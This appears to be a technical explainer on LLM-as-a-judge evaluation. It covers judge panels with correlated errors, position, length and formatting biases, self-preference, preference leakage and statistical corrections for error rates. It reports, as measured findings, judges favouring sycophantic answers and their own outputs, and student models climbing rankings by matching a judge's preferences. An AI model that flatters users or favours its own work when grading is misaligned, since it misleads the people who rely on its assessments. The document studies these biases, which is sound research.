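An obvious response to unreliable judges is to ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are, which has probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The panel's error rate is therefore 10.4%, about half that of a single judge. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, it stays at 20%.

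Real judges are somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to assume that all three give the same verdict on a share ρ of the outputs and judge independently on the rest. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors, and the panel's error rate is

0.2ρ + 0.104(1 − ρ)

When ρ is 0.39, this comes to about 14%.

That is roughly the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. To express the correlation as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey sampling,

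n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. For the nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. An average of their votes is about as noisy as an average of 2.2 independent ones. At this level of correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the figure above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for some pairs being harder than others. The best single judge got 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

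The title overstates the problem a little, because nine effective votes isn't a realistic target. Kohli applied the same formula to groups of ten human labels, drawn at random for each pair of sentences, and got between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. People who never consult each other still tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items. The items are also often ambiguous, so when all nine models disagree with the most common human answer, they may be using a stricter definition of "contradiction". But the result was similar on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a set of paired answers with clearer labels. There the panel had 2.0 effective votes and scored 92.7%, while the best single judge scored 95.5%.

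Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The errors of the two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, while those of Claude and Gemini had one of 0.60. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and, according to Kohli, found that models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) adds that the same study found a high correlation among larger and more accurate models, and that Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. More capable judges may therefore be less independent of one another.

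Rao and Callison-Burch measured shared errors in rubric grading. They compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict without writing out any reasoning. Despite this difference in design, the LLM judges often made the same errors as the decision models. When the first decision model, Jev, was confident and wrong, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the second, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

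Some of these errors may be differences in scoring convention. On a set of essays by language learners, Jev and two of the LLM judges matched the human score exactly only 13–15% of the time, partly because they marked more harshly than the human raters. The raters' instructions may have contained conventions that the judges weren't given. Decider matched the human scores 47–51% of the time, depending on how the researchers posed the question, so AI judges don't have to mark this harshly.

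### When judges agree with a model's description of itself

Judges may also have impressions in common with the models they grade. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models answered 300 questions about their own behaviour. Three LLM judges then rated 2,500 of the models' responses to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of those responses.

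One of the five traits was responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request. Models that described themselves as more responsive got higher ratings from the judges (a correlation of 0.53), but the link with human ratings was much weaker (0.18). A link with the judges' ratings remained after controlling for response length and formatting. Someone who used LLM judges to test whether models describe themselves accurately could therefore wrongly conclude that they do.

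Contreras calls this result suggestive, which seems right. It appeared for only one of the five traits, and the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04), without a correction for testing several traits. The judges and people also agreed fairly well about responsiveness (correlation 0.59). If the effect is real, though, adding more judges with the same tendency wouldn't reveal it.

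### What panels are still good for

A panel usually does better than a typical member. On the first dataset, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their combined vote was 4.5 points more accurate. The best judge did as well as the panel, but an evaluator needs labelled examples to identify it. Without them, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a bad judge. Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges, and five gave 90% as many effective votes as nine.

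Disagreement within a panel is also a useful warning that its verdict may be wrong. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and those verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every disagreement to a person would have covered about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but would have meant reviewing about two-thirds of the pairs and would still have missed the errors in unanimous verdicts.

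Judges can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In Cao and colleagues' JudgeProfile study, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, but they split 8 to 11 over which was better overall. A majority vote settles a case like this by the priorities most common on the panel. An evaluator who knows how much specificity should matter would do better to state that than to rely on the vote.

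More elaborate ways of combining judges have given mixed results. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating each one's typical mistakes, but the more stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that models the correlation did help. Letting judges debate may be worse than a simple vote. When Laddha and colleagues had three small judges criticise one another's verdicts and revise their own, accuracy fell in every configuration they tested. Simple voting among three of the best judges added only 0.06 points.

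Cost can be a better reason than accuracy to combine judges. Rao and Callison-Burch's LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, so an evaluator can save a lot by using a decision model first and passing only its uncertain verdicts to an LLM. But even with the best possible threshold for uncertainty, the combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. For the airline, a different kind of check, such as a program that calculates the refund from the fare rules, would probably help more than a fourth or fifth LLM reading the same conversation.

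## Position, length, style and self-preference in LLM judges

Suppose the airline's staff have written two versions of an email about the $686 refund and ask an LLM judge which one is clearer. The judge picks the first. When they swap the order and ask again, it picks the other email, which is now first. The verdict depended on the order of the emails, which has nothing to do with their clarity.

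A judge is biased when changing something irrelevant to the target quality systematically changes its verdicts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, distinguish this from an ordinary mistake. In simplified form, they write a verdict as

V = f(Q, Z, C)

where Q is the quality of the answers, Z stands for their irrelevant features, such as tone, and C is the context in which the judge sees them. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has misjudged Q, which is a mistake but not a bias. To test for bias, an evaluator changes Z or C, leaves Q alone, and sees whether the verdict moves.

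Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Length is irrelevant to whether a sum is right, but it matters a lot if the answer has to fit in a text message. Judges can also ignore changes that should matter. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) replaced the picture in questions about images with a black square, and GPT-4.1 mini lowered its scores by only about 5% of the maximum possible.

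### Position

The test for position bias is to judge every pair twice, once in each order. There are two common ways to summarise the results. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge's preferred answer changes. The other measure is

|P(first wins) − 0.5|

where P(first wins) is how often the judge picks whichever answer comes first, counting both orders. Each answer comes first exactly once, so a judge that ignores the order scores zero.

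A judge's flip rate and its position bias can differ widely. Suppose the judge sees each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time. Let a be the share of pairs for which it picks the answer shown first both times, and b the share for which it picks the answer shown second both times. If there are no ties, the flip rate is a + b, but the position bias is |a − b| / 2. A judge that flips on 20% of pairs, half of them in each direction, therefore has a position bias of zero. An evaluator could trust its average win rates, but a fifth of its individual verdicts would still be unreliable.

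According to Norman and colleagues, earlier studies found flip rates of 25% to 50%. Their June 2026 study tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks of paired answers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Small and cheap models tended to do worst, although DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) and GPT-5.4 (0.083) were not much better. The researchers switched off or restricted the models' reasoning, so the same judges might do better with full reasoning.

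The table shows six of the judges. For test–retest reliability, 1 means perfect agreement between repeated runs.

| Judge | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) | Test–retest reliability (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
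| GPT-4o mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

Qwen 3 8B gave almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but had the strongest position bias of any judge in the study. Someone who checked it only by rerunning the same prompts would have thought it the best judge. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict almost as often when the order of the answers was swapped, but these changes mostly cancelled out. It was also the least consistent of the judges tested for repeatability, so some of the changes were probably due to chance rather than the order.

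The position bias figures may be about twice as large as the formula would give. If every verdict picks a winner, Qwen's position bias of 0.192 requires a flip rate of at least 38%, but its flip rate was 18.9%. Several other judges' figures conflict in the same way, and for some judges the position bias and flip rate are almost equal. That would happen if the bias figures are |a − b| rather than half of it and nearly all the flips went the same way. Ties may also have affected the figures. Doubling every bias figure wouldn't change the judges' ranking or affect the flip rates.

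On average, answer order mattered more on harder questions. The flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, although the two strongest judges in the table flipped less often on JudgeBench. Order may also matter more in some languages. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen model, which gave the same verdict in both orders 63% of the time in English and 48% in Swahili. These figures are rough because the test used only ten original answers per language.

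Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a simpler test and found less position bias. Five models from 2024 and 2025 compared pairs of identical answers, and none favoured either position by more than 0.04. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the second-largest position bias in the other study. Identical answers are an easy case, because a judge that detects they are the same can declare a tie. The order is more likely to matter when the answers differ and the choice between them is close.

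The usual remedy is to run both orders, keep the verdict if they agree, and otherwise call the pair a tie. This doubles the number of judge calls. On MT-Bench it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people from 63.5% to 68.2%, while the changes for Soumik's other four judges were smaller and could have been chance. People had called 24% of those pairs ties and Flash only 4%, so the extra ties probably helped. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive, the same remedy lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. LLMBar has no true ties, so every tie counted as a mistake.

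Swapping the order of the answers is still worthwhile. If a judge picks the right answer in one order and the wrong one in the other, showing it only one order, chosen at random, would give the right verdict half the time. An evaluator who wants average win rates can count each disagreement between the two orders as half a win for each side and lose nothing. If individual verdicts matter, the disagreements show which pairs a person should look at.

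### Length

Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges and found almost no bias toward longer answers. They measured length bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was less than 0.011 for every judge. Work from around 2023 had attributed 20–40% of the variation in verdicts to effects like length bias. Norman and colleagues conclude that length is now a much smaller practical concern, though they warn that they tested only one way of asking for a comparison.

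Soumik isolated the effect of length more directly. A model wrote 50 short answers and an expanded version of each, meant to add words but no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. All five judges were also in the larger study, so the results can be compared.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answer (Soumik) |
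|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The models are the same, so the conflict can't be explained by newer models having less bias, but the measures differ. The first column compares ordinary answers that differ in quality as well as length, so a strong preference for quality could partly hide a weak preference for length. The second compares answers that are supposed to be equally good, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict.

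But the correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically get a correlation of around 0.02 in either direction by chance, yet all 21 judges came in below 0.011, and 17 of them below 0.005. The calculation may have cancelled out a real effect, for instance by reversing the verdicts but not the length differences when combining the two orders. Until someone checks, these figures are weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

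The other experiment used only 50 pairs, so chance can easily move a score by 0.1, and Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may not be real. In 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter, though Soumik scored these by their actual length. Nobody asked people whether the added explanation was useful. Still, the preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be due to chance.

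Repeating sentences is a cleaner test, since repetition doesn't make an answer more useful. When KC padded answers this way, the small Qwen judge preferred the padded version in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). With so few comparisons, the results show that the problem exists but not much about how common it is.

A longer answer can also be better. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version of each was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. A judge that always preferred the shorter answer would have scored 0%.

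This makes length hard to correct for. The best-known method is length-controlled scoring, from Dubois and colleagues' *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). It uses a statistical model to estimate what a system's win rate against a baseline would be if both wrote answers of the same length. A simplified version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βd

where p is the probability that the judge prefers the system's answer, d is how much longer that answer is, α is the system's advantage at equal length, and β is the effect of length. The evaluator estimates α and β from the judge's verdicts, then sets d to zero. Suppose α is 0, β is 0.4 and the system's answers are one unit longer. The judge prefers them about 60% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

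This correction needs no extra calls to the judge. However, an evaluator can't tell from the verdicts alone why longer answers win. If they win because they are more complete, the method will still attribute some of that advantage to length and lower the system's score. An evaluator can check for this by having people compare a sample of long and short answers.

Better prompts don't seem to reliably fix length bias. In Soumik's most elaborate prompting setup, judges used a rubric, reasoned step by step and compared each pair of answers in both orders. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But four of the five judges also became more favourable to longer answers, and GPT-4o's length-bias score went from −0.04 to +0.28.

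### Formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length or position on most of the judges Soumik tested. The judges compared two versions of the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. The score is the share of Markdown wins minus the share of prose wins, averaged over both orders of presentation. It was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

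To test whether people also prefer the formatted version, two annotators (Soumik and one volunteer) compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs, about what chance would produce. So those four judges consistently preferred a format to which these two readers were nearly indifferent, though two readers are far too few to show what users in general would like.

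The preference also depended on the topic. Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Some of this is probably sensible, because a numbered list helps more in instructions than in a short story. For the airline, bullet points might improve a list of refund steps, but headings would not improve a two-sentence apology.

If formatting doesn't matter to the evaluator, the simplest remedy is to convert every answer to plain text before judging. This takes almost no effort, but it can damage tables and code, and it hides formatting that users will see. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced Claude's score from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60, but a large preference remained.

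### Other cues that make a wrong answer look right

Position, length and formatting are the most familiar biases, but researchers have named many others. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built for their study, covers 12. As well as those three and separate tests for cues about gender and race, it includes:

| Bias | What the judge favours |
|---|---|
| Authority | An answer that cites a source, whether or not the source supports it |
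| Assertiveness | An answer that sounds certain |
| Sycophancy | An answer that agrees with or flatters the user |
| Sentiment | An answer with a particular emotional tone |
| Concreteness | An answer full of figures and technical terms |
| Bandwagon | An answer that most people supposedly prefer |
| Superficial reflection | A second answer introduced as if it were the result of further thought |

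The benchmark starts from pairs of answers that people have already compared. An automated process adds one cue to a pair, and a strong model then removes cases in which the cue has changed which answer is better. The bias score counts only pairs that the judge got right before the cue was added, so errors it would have made without the cue aren't mistaken for bias, as they could be in some earlier tests.

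A judge that guesses will get some verdicts right by luck and then change many of them on a second attempt, even without an added cue. Running the original pairs twice would show how many changes to expect from instability alone.

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges and found significant biases that varied a lot between judges. *BiasScope* (2026) used LLMs to search for biases that nobody had named yet, then built them into a harder version of JudgeBench, on which even powerful judges had high error rates. Both results are compatible with the finding that a current judge has almost no position bias on ordinary pairs. A test that deliberately makes the wrong answer more attractive measures how easily a cue can mislead a judge, not how often wrong answers in normal use come with such a cue.

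Attractive wrong answers like those written for tests can also occur in real use. A seller has an incentive to make its chatbot sound certain, and a model that invents references will produce the kind of wrong answer used in tests for authority bias.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares two remedies that need no training. The first is to warn the judge about a particular bias before it decides. This takes a single call, but the evaluator has to know which bias to expect, and the judge could overreact, for example by distrusting an answer because it contains a genuine citation. The second is to have either the judge itself or a separately trained model criticise the initial verdict, and then ask the judge to decide again, which takes extra calls.

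Zhou and colleagues instead trained judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one had been given an appealing feature irrelevant to its quality. They report that this reduced the biases and mostly preserved the judges' general ability. The method requires building the training data and retraining the judge, and customers of a closed model usually can't retrain it.

### Does a judge favour its own answers?

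Companies often use the same model to write answers and to grade them, so self-preference could distort many comparisons. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), reported that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more strongly. This led people to suspect that a judge might recognise its own work and give it a higher score.

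Counting how often a judge votes for its own answer doesn't isolate self-preference, because a strong model should often win on the quality of its answers. Researchers therefore began to look only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse, and to treat a vote for it as illegitimate. This is an improvement, but it selects questions that are difficult for the judge, on which its verdicts are also least reliable. A judge that chose at random would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and would vote for any other model's wrong answer just as often.

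Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with this by adding a control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer, then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also done worse than the reference. The measure of self-preference is the average of

Δ = s(own answer) − s(other model's answer)

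where s is the probability that the judge votes for the worse answer over the better one. A judge that is merely confused should have the same s in both cases, so Δ should be about zero.

They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The reduction is less dramatic than it sounds, because the earlier measure counted the whole probability of voting for the worse answer, so a judge that guessed at random would have scored 50%. But the control clearly changes the conclusion. On news summaries, the kind of task that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 voted for the worse summary 18 to 23 percentage points less often when it had written that summary than when another model had.

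On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, self-preference remained statistically significant for 7 of 11 models. Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, 19.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference was 23.3 points. Larger models tended to show more self-preference.

A remaining objection is that the judge still has the misconception behind its own mistake but may not share the misconception behind another model's mistake. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were similar but less precise, so shared misconceptions probably don't explain all of the remaining effect.

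Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 open-ended questions, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored each answer out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. Its self-preference is

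β = ρ − ρ₀

where ρ is how often it picked its own answer in both orders. The baseline ρ₀ is how often it picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference score (β), at +0.307, because it picked its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at −0.229, meaning it tended to choose other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three did neither. The average over all 20 was only about +0.02.

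This fits Roytburg and colleagues' result better than it first appears to. Both studies suggest that judges have little self-preference on average, but that some have quite a lot. An average near zero therefore doesn't mean that a particular judge, such as LongCat, has little self-preference.

The individual scores are open to doubt because those from the two models that decided which answers were equal differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for equality. In many of the "equal" pairs, one answer may therefore have been better than the other. In a check on difficult cases, people agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about which pairs were equal.

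The baseline also fails to remove the judge's general style preferences, as Yang and colleagues meant it to. Either of the two answers can be the designated one, so a judge that always gave consistent verdicts would pick the designated answer about half the time, whatever style it preferred. In effect, ρ₀ only measures how often the judge's verdict stays the same when the order of the answers changes. If LongCat writes detailed answers and prefers detailed answers whoever wrote them, it will still get a positive β.

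Some judges look neutral only because their choices depend almost entirely on the order of the answers. Llama 3.2 3B had a β of about zero, but this isn't evidence of fairness. Its ρ and ρ₀ were both 0.7%, which implies that it picked the same answer in both orders for only about 1.4% of pairs.

Yang and colleagues had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of the most biased models by 31.5% on average. The method needs only a new prompt, though the judge has to write more. Step-by-step reasoning was less dependable. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it for several Qwen models.

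### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer

The experiments so far compared pieces of text, so a judge's taste in writing could be mixed up with a preference for itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 30 sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, so no set had a distinctive prose style. The models then scored all 300 sets on a 7-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

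Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points after they adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, although the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that allowed it to differ between judges. In the unadjusted scores, seven of the ten judges seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and other models' sets 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly.

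In a second experiment, the prompt labelled each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Half of these labels were false. The label raised or lowered the score by 0.43 points on average, with no detectable difference between true and false labels. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own. Most both raised the scores of these sets and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's.

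Chae and colleagues repeated the second experiment with full research proposals, which another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale. The label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

The first experiment had no wording to recognise, so it can't rule out a preference for familiar wording. The second shows that evaluators should remove model names and phrases like "your previous answer" from the prompt. This step is simple but easy to forget when a model reviews and revises its own work, because the earlier answer is usually in the conversation, labelled as the model's own.

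### Judges related to the model they grade

A judge can also favour a model that has learned from it. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on answers written by a larger one. If the larger model then acts as the judge, it may reward the student for habits the student picked up from those answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this problem by analogy with test questions leaking into training data.

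They trained copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. The three larger models then judged the students against one another. For two judges i and j, each with its own student, the leakage score is

½ [(wᵢᵢ − mᵢ) / mᵢ + (wⱼⱼ − mⱼ) / mⱼ]

Here wᵢᵢ is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and mᵢ is that student's average win rate over both judges. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

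| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over two benchmarks. A score of 20% or more is easily enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. The effect was larger for smaller student models and grew with the share of training data that came from the judge.

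The last row suggests that this can happen without the judge recognising its student. If recognition were the cause, GPT-4o and Llama should also have favoured their own students when paired with each other. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, Gemini favours different ones, and each student learned its teacher's style. No human ratings in this experiment show which judge's preferences were closer to people's. Either way, a student can climb the ranking by matching the preferences of whichever model will judge it.

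Li and colleagues also count two looser relationships as possible sources of leakage. The judge and the teacher may belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, or one may have been trained on the other's output. An evaluator can avoid the known cases by choosing a judge from another developer, though this may mean paying for a second model or accepting a weaker judge. Unknown cases may remain because developers rarely disclose all their training data. If the airline trained its agent on conversations written by one model, it would be sensible to have a different model grade the agent, and to check whether both models rank a few candidate agents in the same order.

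## Measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them

The airline's staff could find out how good their judge is by labelling a few hundred conversations themselves and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. They would learn little from an agreement rate of, say, 85% alone. If staff consider 90% of the conversations good, a judge that passes everything will agree with them 90% of the time.

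### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's κ, which Krumdick and colleagues used for their finance questions, corrects for chance agreement (pₑ), the agreement you would expect if the judge and the staff each passed their usual share of conversations, chosen at random. If both pass half, pₑ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and 85% agreement gives a κ of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If both pass 90%, pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the same 85% gives a κ of about 0.17. In the second case, staff would fail 20 of 200 conversations and the judge would catch 5 of those 20.

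A drawback of κ is that it depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the judge. A judge that rejects 15% of good outputs and accepts 15% of bad ones gets a κ of 0.70 when half of the outputs are good, but 0.46 when 90% are.

Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with κ for their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85%, and κ from 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than κ for every judge, and they conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate.

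Raw agreement does overstate how well the judge matches people, but more than half of the gap between the 85% raw agreement and the κ of 0.48 seems to come from the treatment of ties. The raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties. The κ apparently includes them, since the paper describes the labels as A, B or tie, with chance agreement of about one third. A κ of 0.48 would then mean a raw agreement of about 65%. This fits the results of Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties and 85% without. So about 20 of the 37 points between 85% and 0.48 come from leaving out ties, and 17 from the correction for chance. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only 10 points.

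On this benchmark, a typical judge agrees with a person about as well as another person does, so a κ of 0.48 is better than it sounds. Two of Zheng and colleagues' human experts agreed 63% of the time with ties included, which is a κ of about 0.44 by the same calculation.

Norman and colleagues' other main result, that the ranking of judges changes a lot between benchmarks, is better supported. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Eleven judges moved by at least four places across the three benchmarks. Some of this movement is noise, because neighbours in the MT-Bench ranking typically differ by less than 0.01. But Llama's fall is too large to be noise, since its κ on JudgeBench was 0.28, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one place above it on MT-Bench, got 0.78.

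The benchmarks also test different things, since MT-Bench is about preferences and JudgeBench is about correctness. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same κ on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but improved on JudgeBench (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61). Someone choosing a judge to check facts would learn very little from the MT-Bench ranking.

### Correcting a pass rate

The judge's false acceptance rate a and false rejection rate r are more useful than κ, because an evaluator can use them to correct the judge's results. If a share θ of the outputs is good, the judge passes a share

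p = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a

of all outputs. The first term is the good outputs that it passes and the second is the bad ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − a) / (1 − a − r)

Epidemiologists use this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate, which makes correction impossible.

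*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the formula for LLM judges. In its main example, a judge accepts 30% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones, so J is 1 − 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.6. If this judge passes 54% of a system's outputs, then (0.54 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 40% of the system's outputs are good. If it passes 84%, then 90% are good. The raw pass rate overstates the quality of weak systems and understates that of strong ones, so a real difference of 50 points looks like 30.

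The ranking of the two systems is still right, though, because the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both. When the rates differ, even the ranking can be wrong.

### How a correction can make a comparison worse

Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 65%. On A's answers, the judge's error rates are a = r = 0.10. B's mistakes are more convincing, so a is 0.40 on B's answers, while r is 0.05.

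| Model | True rate | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with A's error rates | Corrected with the model's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 66% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 75.75% | 82% | 65% |

The raw scores put the worse model ahead by about 10 points. An evaluator who measures the judge's errors on A and applies the same correction to both models increases that lead to 12 points. The evaluator gets the right answer only by correcting B's score with the judge's error rates on B.

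Agreement rates wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge is right about 90% of A's answers and 83% of B's. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a judge agrees with people 85% of the time, the pass rate it gives a model can be off by up to 15 points in either direction. In the worst case, it could reverse the ranking of two models almost 30 points apart.

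A judge is quite likely to have different error rates for different models, since judges tend to miss a larger share of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, and LLM judges marked their answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

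| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference (explained below) | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a wrong result with high confidence, much further from the truth than the raw scores. This happened because the formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error in a or r. J was about 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The last method got the direction right, but its interval still excluded the true value.

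Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking the difference, ΔJ, before sharing a correction. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where Mistral's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The two models were practically tied in mathematics, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A small ΔJ is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction safely.

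We can't infer from Fiedler's two main cases how often such reversals happen, because the models are small and a J of 0.09 is very poor. With a J of 0.8 or 0.9, which a current judge can reach on many tasks, the same mismatch in error rates would distort the results much less.

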